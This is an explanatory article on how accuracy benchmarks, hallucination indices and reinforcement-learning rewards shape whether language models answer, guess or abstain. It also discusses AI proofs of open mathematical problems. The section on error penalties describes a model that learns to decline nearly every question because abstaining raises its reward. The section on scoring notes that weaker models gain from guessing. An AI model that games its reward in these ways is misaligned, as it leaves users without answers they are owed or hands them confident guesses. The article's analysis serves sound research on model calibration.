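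On SimpleQA Verified, attempting one more question adds an average of 2p to the numerator of the score F and 1 to the denominator, where p is the probability of answering correctly. Answering therefore raises the expected score if p is greater than about F/2. This threshold is lower for weaker models, so they have more incentive to guess. Model A should answer whenever it is more than 39% confident, and Model C whenever it is more than 14% confident.

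An index that combines accuracy with a hallucination rate can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose the index gives up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for abstentions as a share of all responses that are not correct. Model A earns 7.7 points for accuracy and 0.43 for abstaining, a total of 8.13. If it then correctly answers one of the two questions it had declined, its accuracy points rise to 7.8, but only one of its 22 remaining failures is an abstention, which earns 0.23. The total falls to 8.03. With a simple penalty for each wrong answer, a correct answer never lowers the score.

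### Training models to judge their own answers

A penalty can improve a model's choices only if the model can estimate which answers are likely to be wrong. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that large language models can do this. The models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could often estimate whether an answer they had proposed was true. The researchers also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would answer it correctly. Those predictions carried over partly to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated on them.

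Reinforcement learning can reward such estimates directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer along with a stated confidence q, and replaced the usual reward with

$$R=r-(q-r)^2$$

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, used here as a penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

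$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

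Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The first term matters because training on calibration alone can reduce a model to random guessing, as the earlier DPO experiment showed. A model trained with both terms still answers every question, but a user or program can discard answers below a chosen confidence level.

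Training a model to abstain by penalising its errors is riskier, because a model can score higher by declining every question than by answering them all. With a penalty of 3 points per error, a model that never answered would score zero per 100 questions, while Gekhman and colleagues' ordinary model would score −128 and their model trained to say "I don't know" would score about −30.

The best policy is still to answer some questions, but training may not find it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 30% of questions and a 10% chance on the rest. With the same penalty, answering only the first kind earns an average of 0.18 points per question, declining everything earns 0, and answering everything earns −1.64. If the first updates mainly strengthen a general tendency to decline, the reward rises before the model has learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. The model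 may then stop answering almost entirely. Most groups of responses would contain only abstentions, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups.

In this example, starting with a smaller penalty removes the incentive to decline every question. With a penalty of 0.25 points, answering everything earns an average of 0.175, but the model can still gain by declining the harder group. The developer could raise the penalty once the model has learned to tell the groups apart. The model may still end up with too high or too low a threshold for answering if its training questions are much harder or easier than the ones users ask.

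### Correct answers that no training text contained

The same generation of models that gets many factual questions wrong has also solved problems that no person had. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) presents the proof and a version from the next day in the proof-checking language Lean. The result also implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

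This proof didn't exist yet, so the model could not have copied it from its training text. The text did contain the conjecture, many related techniques and mathematicians' opinions on whether the conjecture was true, so a good predictor might have guessed the answer. The case therefore refutes the claim that a system built on text prediction can give only answers that someone has already written down.

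Millidge argues that a perfect predictor, asked to solve an open problem, would continue with a remark that nobody has a solution. A proof from one of OpenAI's reasoning models wouldn't refute this argument, because OpenAI trains those models with reinforcement learning, which can reward finding a proof over giving the reply a typical writer would give.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing before their November release. They also formalised the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, translating it into a form that a computer can check. This shows how much of a long argument such models can now get exactly right.

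A system can prove a famous conjecture and still get a simple date wrong because only the proof can be checked automatically. If each attempt at a proof has a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the proof checker Lean can identify. Three thousand guesses at an obscure person's birthday will almost certainly include the right date too, but the guesses alone don't show which date is right.

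Successful proofs make the news and failed attempts usually don't, so we can't use the local smoothing proof to estimate how often the same models would be right about unsolved problems when nobody can check their answers.

### Separating the causes of a model's accuracy

None of these results isolates the effect of next-token training, because post-training also shapes a released model, and the system may reason at length, make many attempts and test them before answering. Mythos 5.1 might have a better net score than Opus 5 because it predicts text better, because its post-training was different, or both.

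In the first stage of training, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 learned to predict not only human writing but also synthetic text generated by other models. If those other models had been through post-training, their text would reflect some of its effects, and a lower loss on that text would partly measure how well the new models imitate them.

The closed-book tests remove one cause by turning off web search. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer can change how often a model answers without much changing its net score. To go further, a company would have to test the same base model before and after each stage of post-training, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it published GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. For a result like the local smoothing proof, the company would also have to report how many attempts failed and how well the base model does with the same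 number of attempts and the same checker.
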